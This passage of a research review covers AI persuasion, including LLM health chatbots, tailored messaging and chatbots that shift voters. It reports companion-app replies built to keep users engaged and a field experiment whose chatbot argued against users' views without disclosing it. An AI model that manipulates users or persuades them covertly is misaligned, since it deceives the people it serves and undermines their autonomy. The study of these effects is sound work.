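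None of the experiments followed people for long enough to show whether these replies bring daily users of companion apps back more often or keep them up late, which matters more for those users. The ratings suggest that the most aggressive replies would drive users away, since people who read the plea or the pretend restraint were much more inclined to quit the app. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not make them more likely to say they would quit.

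## Can AI-tailored messages change health habits?

A single message can keep someone talking to a companion app for another minute, but changing health habits is harder because people mostly have to act on health messages later, often repeatedly, with no chatbot in front of them. Tailored messages had small effects on health behaviour before LLMs existed. Only a few randomised trials have given people an LLM chatbot and measured their behaviour. The trial with the clearest success compared its chatbot with ordinary local vaccine promotion.

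### What tailoring achieved before LLMs

In the older method, people answer questions about themselves, and software uses their answers to assemble a letter or leaflet from passages that experts wrote in advance. For example, a smoker who has tried to quit twice gets the passage about relapse, and one who worries about gaining weight gets a different passage.

In 2010, Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored messages, with 106,243 participants. According to the summary in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, 56% of people who got tailored messages had regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups, or about one extra person for every 17 who got the messages. *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults* reports that a 2007 review by Noar and colleagues found tailored printed materials slightly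 better at changing behaviour than whatever the control groups received. For smoking, *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* cites a review in which tailored materials were 1.28 times as effective as untailored materials or none. If 5 in 100 smokers would have quit anyway, 6 or 7 would quit with tailored materials.

Gains of this size are worth having when a letter costs pennies and goes to a million people, but some of the gain may come from getting any message at all. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* separates that effect from the effect of tailoring. In all six studies that compared a tailored message with no message, or with one about something else, the tailored message led to significantly more activity. Only one of the six that compared it with a generic message about exercise found a significant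 difference. Three more also favoured the tailored message, but not significantly, so tailoring may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect.

The same doubt applies to the evidence on mammograms. The Little Haiti review describes the control groups as untailored, whereas *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* lists the 2010 analysis under inactive controls. The latter paper also describes a meta-analysis of computer programmes for smoking and drinking, which found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations against a placebo and 0.10 against an active alternative. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* covers 23 studies, and tailoring added nothing in 6 of them.

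Repeating a message may matter as much as tailoring it. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media* describes an experiment on eating fruit and vegetables in which tailored materials did better than standard ones when people got four mailings, but not when they got only one.

LLMs could improve on these older methods because they can answer questions nobody anticipated and keep answering for weeks. The older research suggests testing this by comparing a chatbot with no help at all, to see whether it is worth offering to people who currently get none, and with a good leaflet, to see whether the AI is necessary.

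### A chatbot for parents in China

The most encouraging trial concerns the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in Shanghai and Anhui province. They randomly assigned 180 school classes to two groups. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database of checked facts, including where to get the vaccine and how to book. The others got only the usual local promotion. The researchers analysed 2,671 parents, after losing about 19% of each group.

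| Within two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked a vaccination or had one | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Had one, according to official records | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The headline result, in the middle row, is a rise of 5.3 percentage points. Most of that rise comes from bookings that parents reported themselves, and parents who had been given a chatbot may have felt some pressure to report one. The official records show 17 vaccinations among 1,294 girls in the chatbot group and one among 1,377 in the other. That difference of 1.2 points is small but unlikely to be luck (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 1.9, ignoring the assignment by class).

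The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. About three-quarters were willing before the trial, and the share fell by 3 or 4 points in both groups. Parents' knowledge of HPV did improve, by 0.7 points on a 10-point test. Many parents already wanted the vaccine for their daughters, and something in those two weeks seems to have mobilised a few of them to arrange it.

Hou and colleagues accept that reminders alone may have raised parents' interest in the vaccine. Coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days, which repeatedly reminded them that the vaccine existed, while the other parents got no such reminders. The typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted under three minutes. A third group that got links to a leaflet equally often would have shown whether the conversations had any effect beyond the reminders.

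Of the parents who talked with a version of the chatbot that played a friendly nurse, 9.6% booked or completed a vaccination, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the "expert" version. Hou and colleagues interpret this as support for simpler, warmer language. But the researchers did not randomly assign parents to the nurse version, and parents who tried both versions may already have been keener to vaccinate.

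### A chatbot against a government leaflet

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) made a tougher comparison in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. One group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine, which was about 600 to 700 words long. Two further groups spent at least three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot, which wrote in its usual style for one group and kept each reply to three sentences for the other.

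Both chatbots tailored their messages to each parent and adapted them during the conversation. A week earlier, parents had rated their reasons for not vaccinating, and the researchers gave the chatbot each parent's top reason.

| Compared with no message | Intention straight afterwards (0–100) | Intention after 45 days | Odds of reporting a vaccination by day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | +13.5 | +5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 1.57 times (0.82 to 3.03) |
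| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | +3.7 (−0.05 to 7.5) | 1.72 times (0.89 to 3.31) |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 | +3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) | 1.14 times (0.56 to 2.29) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Straight after reading or chatting, all three groups were more inclined to vaccinate than the group with no message, and the chatbot with short replies did significantly worse than the government material. After 45 days, only the government material still had a statistically significant effect. The trial doesn't establish that this effect lasted longer than the chatbots', because the gap between the government material and either chatbot on day 45 was 2 or 3 points, which could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the chatbots were not much better than the government material. For the chatbot in its usual style, the interval on day 45 includes an advantage of at most about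 2 points out of 100.

Knowing each parent's main objection evidently didn't help much. On average, parents rated side effects as their most important objection, and a competent vaccine leaflet covers those anyway. Tailoring is more useful when people's reasons differ and a standard text can't cover them all.

The trial detected no effect of any intervention on vaccination itself, but it could easily have missed one. Only 82 children across all four groups had been vaccinated by day 45, according to their parents. The researchers had planned for 431 parents in each group but recruited about 324 per group. The results are compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of vaccination to about three times the odds, so they provide very little evidence about whether the chatbots worked. American parents could also click a link to book at a pharmacy, but hardly anyone did, and nobody did in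 the group that read the government material.

More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 started the session but never answered the question about intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. All of them were being paid $18 an hour. The parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, and they are the people a health service would most want to reach.

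The two HPV trials differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other. The Chinese parents had two weeks of access, repeated links and practical information about booking, and their chatbot wasn't compared with a leaflet. They were also easier to mobilise because most were already willing to vaccinate, while the parents in the Western trial initially rated their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100.

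Sehgal and colleagues mention two further Chinese trials, on pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing, in which chatbots did improve behaviour. Those chatbots followed rules or mixed several methods, and were not LLMs. They were also part of a health service that could supply what they recommended, which may explain their success better than the content of their messages does.

### Four weeks of counted steps

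Walking is easier to study than vaccination because a watch or phone can record it every day. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks. Half had a version with an LLM coach that discussed their goals, wrote weekly plans and sent personal notifications. The rest had the same app without the LLM, and could still set goals, make plans and track their progress.

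Both groups became much more active. On average, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled from 36% to 72%. That share rose from 31% to 74% in the LLM group and from 41% to 71% in the group without the LLM, so the LLM group's rise on its own is little evidence that the LLM helped.

The LLM group's increase was 692 steps a day smaller than the other group's, with an interval for the difference of about −1,540 to +155. Its activity held up slightly better from week to week, but both differences could be chance. Jörke and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and say they had not designed the study to detect such differences. Still, nothing in the study suggests that the LLM got people to walk more. Both groups used an app, so the study can't show how much of the shared increase came from the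 app and how much from joining a study and wearing a watch.

People in the LLM group spent 5.6 times as long in the app, and their belief that exercise was doing them good rose by 1.2 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.8. The researchers suggest that such changes in outlook may bring benefits later, but four weeks is too short to tell. Many people liked the coach's gentleness, but it could also have made the coach less effective. One participant complained that it kept offering to reduce the plan and was almost talking them out of exercising.

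In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people used three versions of a GPT-4o exercise coach on WhatsApp for six weeks. The versions differed only in how much empathy they showed. Step counts rose more with the empathetic versions, although people could barely tell the versions apart and often rated the unempathetic one as more useful. With only 13 participants, one person's holiday or injury could produce a difference like that.

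Older chatbots have a better record, but only because researchers have tested them more. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which pre-LLM chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day, or about seven minutes of walking. *Creating customized chatbots with ChatGPT to promote physical activity* cites a meta-analysis of AI chatbots that found a gain in daily steps of 0.28 SD. These figures mostly show that a fairly crude chatbot can already help, though people sometimes cite them in support of LLM coaches. The case for LLM coaches depends on whether they help more than older chatbots, and the Bloom study is one of the few that have tested this.

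The evidence on smoking is at an even earlier stage. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining a chatbot with a text-message programme was practical and whether people liked it. The study gave 23 smokers both for four weeks but had no comparison group, so it could not have shown that the chatbot helped anyone quit.

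### Trials that stopped at intentions

Researchers more commonly measure what people prefer or intend than what they do. Jörke and colleagues note that most studies of LLMs and health behaviour have involved a single session or no live use. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, for example, 632 people compared exercise messages from a specially trained LLM with messages from human experts. When the messages matched the person's readiness to exercise, 68% preferred the LLM's, but the study didn't measure whether participants then exercised.

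Sehgal and colleagues describe another American trial on HPV, in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and they reported their intentions in the same session. In an experiment on bowel cancer, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but not to have a colonoscopy, which takes far more time and preparation. So even intentions can be harder to shift when the behaviour is more demanding.

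### Texts that raised intentions but not vaccinations

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues tested the same messages in a survey and on real patients, and showed that intentions can be a misleading guide to behaviour. Their work, published in 2024 and summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, did not test AI. People wrote the messages, and everyone in a group got the same text.

In autumn 2022, researchers sent texts about the new COVID-19 booster to patients of UCLA Health, a large health system in California, and checked vaccination records four weeks later. The analysis covered 314,824 people. Among those who got no text, 12.4% had received the booster. The 14 texts raised the vaccination rate by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the most effective one raised it by 1.9.

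Some of the texts added a reason to the reminder. For example, they explained how the booster differed from earlier vaccines or praised patients for having had their first doses. In an online experiment with 1,774 Americans, the added reasons raised intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, compared with a plain reminder. Among the patients, they changed vaccination rates by between −0.1 and +0.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

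Expert judgement did no better. The researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences which of three other texts would work best, and 34 chose one that suggested getting a flu jab at the same visit. Two of the three texts suggested this, so about 27 people would have chosen one by guessing. Those two texts worked no better than the plain one.

The margins of error allow for a gain of up to about 0.9 points from the added reasons, nearly as much as an average text achieved. The gap between intention and behaviour is only one possible explanation for the result. Another is that the people online were paid to read the message, whereas patients could stop reading after the first line. Patients had also been hearing about COVID-19 vaccines for nearly two years, so there may have been little left to tell them.

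UCLA Anderson Review reports that adding a link to an informational video to a text message in 2021 did not raise vaccinations, although earlier research had suggested such videos would raise people's intentions to get vaccinated. Kaiser Permanente likewise reports that emails to its members about flu vaccination and heart health did not improve vaccination rates. So even if an LLM writes a more convincing text than a health service's staff, it may not get more people vaccinated than a plain reminder does.

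Reminders alone may also explain some of the effect in the Chinese trial. A single text in California raised vaccinations by about as many percentage points as two weeks with a chatbot and several reminders raised confirmed vaccinations in China. The two places differ too much for a direct comparison, but the similar results are a good reason to include a group that gets only the reminders.

In autumn 2024, Geisinger, an American health system, tested whether choosing the text message for each patient increases flu vaccination. *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, compared flu vaccinations among patients sent personalised texts, unpersonalised texts or no texts. The results do not seem to be public yet.

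### Cost, access and habit

Signing one of the petitions described earlier took only a name and an email address, but the Chinese parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for the locally made one or $183 for the imported one that most of them preferred. Of the households, 44% earned less than about $14,000 a year. The imported vaccine was also so scarce that people often waited six months or longer. Hou and colleagues think cost and scarcity are a large part of why half the parents in the chatbot group consulted a professional but only 7% booked or vaccinated.

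Small inconveniences can also affect behaviour. In the California experiment, texts that linked to one pharmacy chain raised the vaccination rate by 0.5 percentage points more than texts that linked to a national website listing many places. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it was larger than the effect of any of the added reasons.

Exercise, diet and smoking are difficult in another way, because one decision isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot persuades Maria to walk to the hospital instead of driving. She has to decide again the next morning, when it is raining, and again after a night shift. The effect of one conversation has to last all week against her habit of driving, which takes no thought. An LLM coach, unlike a leaflet, could in principle talk to her every morning. But in Bloom, people who had an LLM coach for four weeks walked no further than people who had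 only the app.

Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where schools give the HPV vaccine free. Willing parents there have little left to arrange, so a chatbot would mostly be talking to parents who don't want the vaccine. The trial by Sehgal and colleagues is a better guide to that situation, and it found that a government leaflet did at least as well as the chatbot.

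## Does tailoring the message to the person add anything?

In the vaccine trial in the United States, Britain and Canada, the chatbots had information about each parent's main objection and did no better than a government leaflet. That doesn't show that the information was useless, because a chatbot and a leaflet differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers have to give the same AI the same task with and without information about the person.

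Several teams have compared AI persuasion with and without tailoring, nearly always measuring the effect on attitudes. Tailoring seems to make the AI a little more persuasive, but by less than several other changes to the AI do.

### A donation experiment that can't answer the question

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, rated one of the world's most effective charities. Some first talked with an LLM that argued for the malaria charity and tailored its argument to them. Others read a fixed, LLM-written message, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic. Compared with the control group, the tailored conversations raised donations to the malaria charity by 46.6% and the fixed message by 28.7%.

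The 46.6% combines the effects of tailoring and of arguing for the malaria charity, because the control group's chat did neither. The title could lead readers to credit it all to personalisation. The fixed message, which made the same kind of argument without a conversation, had well over half as large an effect. People who had the conversation gave about 14% more than people who read the message (1.466 / 1.287 = 1.14), but that gap doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because a conversation may also take longer, hold people's attention better and contain more arguments. To isolate it, the experiment needed a fourth group, whose chatbot argued for the malaria charity without tailoring its case to the person.

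*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,949 people and gains of 45.9% and 28.7%. Its figures are nearly the same as the other version's, but it attributes the gains to compelling evidence. The experiment's design can't show which explanation is right.

### Six charities and ten cents

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* provides the most direct behavioural test. It compared generic, personalised and falsely personalised donation appeals, and measured how much of a $0.10 bonus people gave to each of six real American cancer charities. Participants could keep whatever they didn't give, and the researchers told them that they would pass the donations on. So real money was at stake, but it was at most ten cents per person and came from the researchers.

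Each participant saw six short social media posts on one page, one for each charity. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three, and each set had one generic, one tailored and one falsely tailored post. GPT-4.5 got the same instructions every time, except that the instructions for the tailored posts included a description of the audience. White and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison.

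The tailoring was fairly crude. It used age group, sex, left or right politics, and whether the person was religious, which gives 24 possible profiles. A nurse named Maria might get a post written for middle-aged, left-leaning, religious women, but it wouldn't be tailored to her job.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts each got 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic posts 11.1%, a significant difference of about a quarter of a cent. Those figures combine posts by humans and AI. Among the AI's posts alone, tailored ones did not raise significantly more in either experiment, though the difference in the second was close to significant.

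Based on a rough estimate from the published significance tests, tailoring added about 0.07 cents in donations per AI post in the first experiment and 0.27 cents in the second. The pooled estimate is 0.15 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.3. The AI's posts raised about 1.4 cents each, so tailoring may have increased donations by about a tenth, though the true increase could be anywhere from nothing to a fifth.

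The researchers suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because its human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, while those in the first had to address many different groups. That can't explain the AI's results, because the second experiment reused the AI's posts from the first. The AI's apparent improvement may well be due to chance.

Donations to all six charities also came out of the same ten cents, so if Maria gave more to the charity whose post suited her, she had less left for the others. The experiment therefore shows which appeals people favour when they see several at once, but a charity that tailored all its appeals might not raise more in total.

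The other behavioural evidence is harder to interpret. In the phishing trial at Braunschweig, for instance, emails with personal details got more clicks than generic ones, but the two kinds of email also covered different topics.

### Attitude studies that found a benefit

The remaining tests measured people's opinions of a message, their views on an issue or what they said they would do. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven studies with 1,788 people, in which GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote adverts and political appeals to suit particular psychological profiles. In several of the studies, people who scored higher on extraversion were keener on an advert written for extraverts, and the same pattern appeared for openness to new experience. Tailoring to agreeableness made no detectable difference.

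Six of the seven studies, like the first two Facebook campaigns of 2017, included no generic message, which may make matching look better than it is. For the last study, the researchers went back to 297 people who had taken a personality test at least six months earlier and picked the trait on which each person was furthest from average. ChatGPT then wrote adverts for that trait (one prompt asked for a trainer advert for someone "disorganized and careless"), and the researchers compared these with generic ones. According to the abstract, personalised messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

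The results were weaker when the researchers asked about money. The finding that extraverts would pay $33 more for an iPhone came from a study in which everyone saw four adverts in turn. In a later study, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert and one political speech. They still rated the matched versions as more persuasive, but matching had no significant effect on what they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. The later design is more realistic, because outside a study people rarely see the versions written for other people.

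In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 debated with people, sometimes with personal information about them. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. This is good evidence that an AI with a profile can be persuasive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the persuader differs as well as the information. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it.

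### Attitude studies that found little or nothing

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and untailored written messages. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. It used up to nine facts about the person, such as age, education and party, used incorrect facts, or wrote the best message it could without personal facts. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

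| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Each extra fact used about the person added 0.13 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

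On NATO, GPT-4 was less persuasive when it tailored its message than when it used a generic one. A study without the generic message would have found a large benefit from tailoring, 5.6 points against 1.0.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from tailoring. The published p-value implies that the average difference between tailored and generic messages lies between −3.6 and +0.9 points.

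Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their two studies covered controversial American issues.

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. In its three experiments, 19 models tried to persuade people in Britain on 707 political issues, and the analysis covers 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

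- They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with this information plus nine further details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI.
- They trained a second model to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade this particular person, given the same information, and sent the reply it chose.

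Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Untailored conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points, so tailoring made the AI about 5% more persuasive. No single method added more than a point, and other changes had larger effects than tailoring.

| Change to the AI | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
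| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open-source models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |

The rows come from different comparisons, so small differences between them mean little. But a campaign using this AI would have gained about five times as much from a single instruction asking for more facts as from collecting data on every voter.

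The 0.43-point effect is also well within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts's results allow, so the two studies are compatible. The larger study could detect an effect that the smaller one would probably have missed.

### Genetically modified food in China

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters what kind of information a chatbot has about a person. In China, 813 people discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot had no advance information about some participants. For the others, it had their demographic details, their view of the food's risks, or both.

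Attitudes improved in every group, on average from 3.8 to 4.6 on a 7-point scale. Tailoring to demographic details added 0.06 points over the generic chatbot, and tailoring to views on risk added 0.11, but neither gain was significant. Tailoring to both added 0.19 points, a significant gain. Xi and colleagues conclude that tailoring helps only when it combines broad facts about a person with that person's beliefs about the issue.

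The data don't show that the combination has any extra effect, though it plausibly could. The two separate gains add up to 0.17 points, almost exactly what the combination achieved, so the results fit two small effects added together. The interval for the combined gain runs from about 0.02 to 0.37, and the gain would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of tailoring.

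The combined version added 0.26 points among the 257 people who already took a favourable view of the risks and 0.16 among everyone else. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that tailoring works only on people who are already sympathetic. People in all groups also said they were more willing to eat the food, but the study didn't require anyone to eat it.

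### Why the results differ

Some generic messages are hard to improve. A 200-word message fits only a few arguments, so it may get worse if GPT-4 drops its best one to make room for something about the reader's age or politics. This could explain why the generic message was the most persuasive in the results on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader.

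The donation experiments offer some support for the idea that tailoring adds less when the generic message is already good. In both, tailoring increased the likes that human writers' posts received but did not significantly increase the AI's. In the second, the AI's generic posts already scored 0.65 on a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), compared with 0.34 for the humans'. Donations did not show the same pattern, so the idea may apply more to what people like than to what they give.

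Tailoring can also fail because the profile is wrong. Suppose a correct profile raises the average donation by *g* and an incorrect one lowers it by *l*, both compared with a generic message. Tailoring then pays only if the share of correct profiles is above

*l* / (*g* + *l*).

In the first donation experiment, the AI's tailored posts gained about 0.07 cents and its falsely tailored ones lost about 0.12, so the profile would have to be right at least 63% of the time for tailoring to break even. In the second, the gain was 0.27 cents and the loss only about 0.05, which lowers the threshold to about 17%. Both thresholds are very uncertain. They are also based on the assumption that wrong profiles are wrong about everything, as the false profiles in the experiments were meant to be. A charity's records are more likely to have one detail wrong. The researchers advise fundraisers to use generic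 appeals if they doubt their data.

Most of these studies measured personality by asking participants about themselves, but an advertiser usually has to guess it from what people like or buy. If the guesses correlate with the real trait at 0.4, for example, matching gives about 40% of the benefit it would give with a perfect measure.

Even a correct profile helps only if the AI can predict what people who fit it care about. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which language models poorly represented the opinions of American demographic groups. They also suggest that training pushes models towards a single typical view for each group, so a message written for "a Democrat" may seem stereotyped to many Democrats.

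The kind of trait used to tailor the message probably matters too. The studies with the clearest benefits used personality or moral values, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political facts. But the studies also differ in their topics and outcomes. A phone advert's appeal depends largely on its style, which is easy to adapt to an extravert, and the researchers asked people what they thought of the advert. People reading about sanctions against China may want to know what the sanctions would achieve. Nobody has swapped the traits while keeping everything else the same, so personality may not explain the clearer benefits.

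*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested moral reframing, which means presenting an issue in terms of the person's core values. Chatbots told to do this were less persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The reframing chatbots may have been poor at working out people's values, so a chatbot with a reliable measure of those values might do better.

Finally, the AI may already have learned what it needed from the conversation. Participants in the *Science* study exchanged an average of seven messages with the AI, so the 0.43 points are what a profile added when the AI was already adapting to the participants. In the Chinese experiment, everyone, including the group without tailoring, began by telling the chatbot their main concern about genetically modified food.

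If this explanation is right, a profile should help more with one-way messages, where the AI can't learn about the person as it goes. But Hackenburg and Margetts used one-way messages and found no benefit. The advantage of conversations over messages also doesn't show how much adapting to each reply adds, because conversations differ in other ways. Those in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average and gave the AI room for many more factual claims, which are associated with larger changes in attitude.

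### Teeny and Matz's case for asking when

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a 2024 letter. They argued that researchers should ask when AI tailoring works, rather than whether it does, and warned against treating one null result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with the warning and said they had never concluded that tailoring was ineffective. They had tested one model with one way of writing the instructions, and expected later studies to find benefits that theirs had not.

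In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), Teeny and Matz sort studies by the source and type of personal information used, how complex the tailoring is, and how the message reaches people. By this scheme, a short post that uses four demographic facts is a very different treatment from a nine-minute conversation that uses someone's own explanation of their views, so their results may differ.

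Teeny expects psychological information to work better than demographics. In Kellogg Insight, he gives the example of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film trailer to a science-fiction fan who can't stand dragons and elves. An AI with this information could choose a different film. He also thinks that combining several traits may help, but that too much tailoring can seem creepy. Combining traits may also be difficult. When Teeny, Matz and their colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it tended to add a passage for each trait instead of writing one message that suited the whole person, so they used a single trait.

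It makes sense to ask when tailoring works, because an average effect near zero can hide cases where it helps and cases where it does harm. The NATO and China results show that harm is possible. But anyone can blame a null result on the wrong trait or the wrong model, so the claim that tailoring sometimes works may become impossible to disprove. To avoid this, researchers would have to first predict which people and topics will benefit, then test tailored messages against a good generic one.

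The *Science* study also suggests that the benefit is likely to be small in political conversations. Its models were given people's opinions, their reasons in their own words and nine other facts about them, but no method of using this information added more than one point out of 100. Tailoring works only if different people respond to different arguments, and the researchers interpret the small gain as a sign that people's responses don't differ much. The models did not have personality scores, so Teeny and Matz could still be right that deeper psychological information would help more. Teeny himself says that, for now, AI is more useful for targeting adverts than for personalising messages.

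A benefit of this size would be hard to detect in behaviour. The persuasive chats in the second petition experiment raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. If a profile made them 5% more effective, as it did for attitudes in the *Science* study, it would add about one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers might need as many as 39,000 people in each group, about four times the number in the whole experiment. A campaign that held a million such conversations would gain about 10,000 signatures from the profiles, compared with nearly 200,000 from the conversations.

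## What happens in real campaigns, where nobody is paid to listen?

A million conversations like those in the second petition experiment would get a campaign nearly 200,000 signatures, but it would first have to find a million people willing to talk. The researchers paid their participants, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people who are busy with something else, and most of them ignore it. Experiments show that chatbots can change which candidate voters say they prefer, but the evidence from campaigns that have used chatbots on the public is mostly about how few people reply.

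### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on voters in *Nature* in 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people said whether they preferred Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and explained why in writing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, the researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot, which spent about six minutes arguing for a randomly chosen candidate. The results therefore combine the effects of tailoring and of the conversation itself.

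Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at about four times the average effect of the political adverts that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. Lin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The shifts were roughly 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

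These are large effects for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. But Lin and colleagues measured opinions and voting intentions (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026), and a point on a preference scale is not a percentage point of votes. The average would rise by four points if every likely Trump voter moved from 10 to 14 out of 100, but they would all still prefer Trump. It would rise by about as much if one in twenty moved by 78 points and the rest didn't move, and Harris might then gain 5% of these voters.

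The first of these seems closer to what happened. Science News reports that the chatbots made people warmer towards the opposing candidate but did not change how they felt about their own. A Trump supporter who thinks slightly better of Harris but no worse of Trump has little reason to switch. Voters also hear from the other side before polling day.

Some of the effect on elections could come from mobilising existing supporters rather than changing minds. People who talked with a chatbot that supported their own candidate became firmer in their preference, and firmer supporters may be more likely to vote. The researchers did not check whether these people voted.

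### AI on the phone

A 2026 study in *PNAS* used live phone calls instead of text. About 4,300 American adults discussed politics with an AI caller with a male or female voice. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls* that the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the caller was. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper's account, adds that the outcome depended on the topic and the listener.

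A campaign can conclude that it needn't worry much about which of the two voices to use. Whether the calls are worth making still depends on how much a call moves people compared with no call, and on how many voters would stay on the line with a machine.

Some voters may resent the contact. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they had just named. The researchers varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaigner or chatbot tried to change the person's mind by adapting its arguments to what they said. The study reports that people judged the contact less favourably when it came from AI, and also when it was meant to persuade. But the contact was imagined, and someone who disapproves of AI canvassing in a survey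 may still reply to a friendly text.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

The conversations in these experiments were about politics from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how well an AI persuades people when politics only comes up in passing. In this field experiment, 3,160 people each used a chatbot for eight weeks. Kalla built one group's chatbot to argue against each user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without disclosing this to them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

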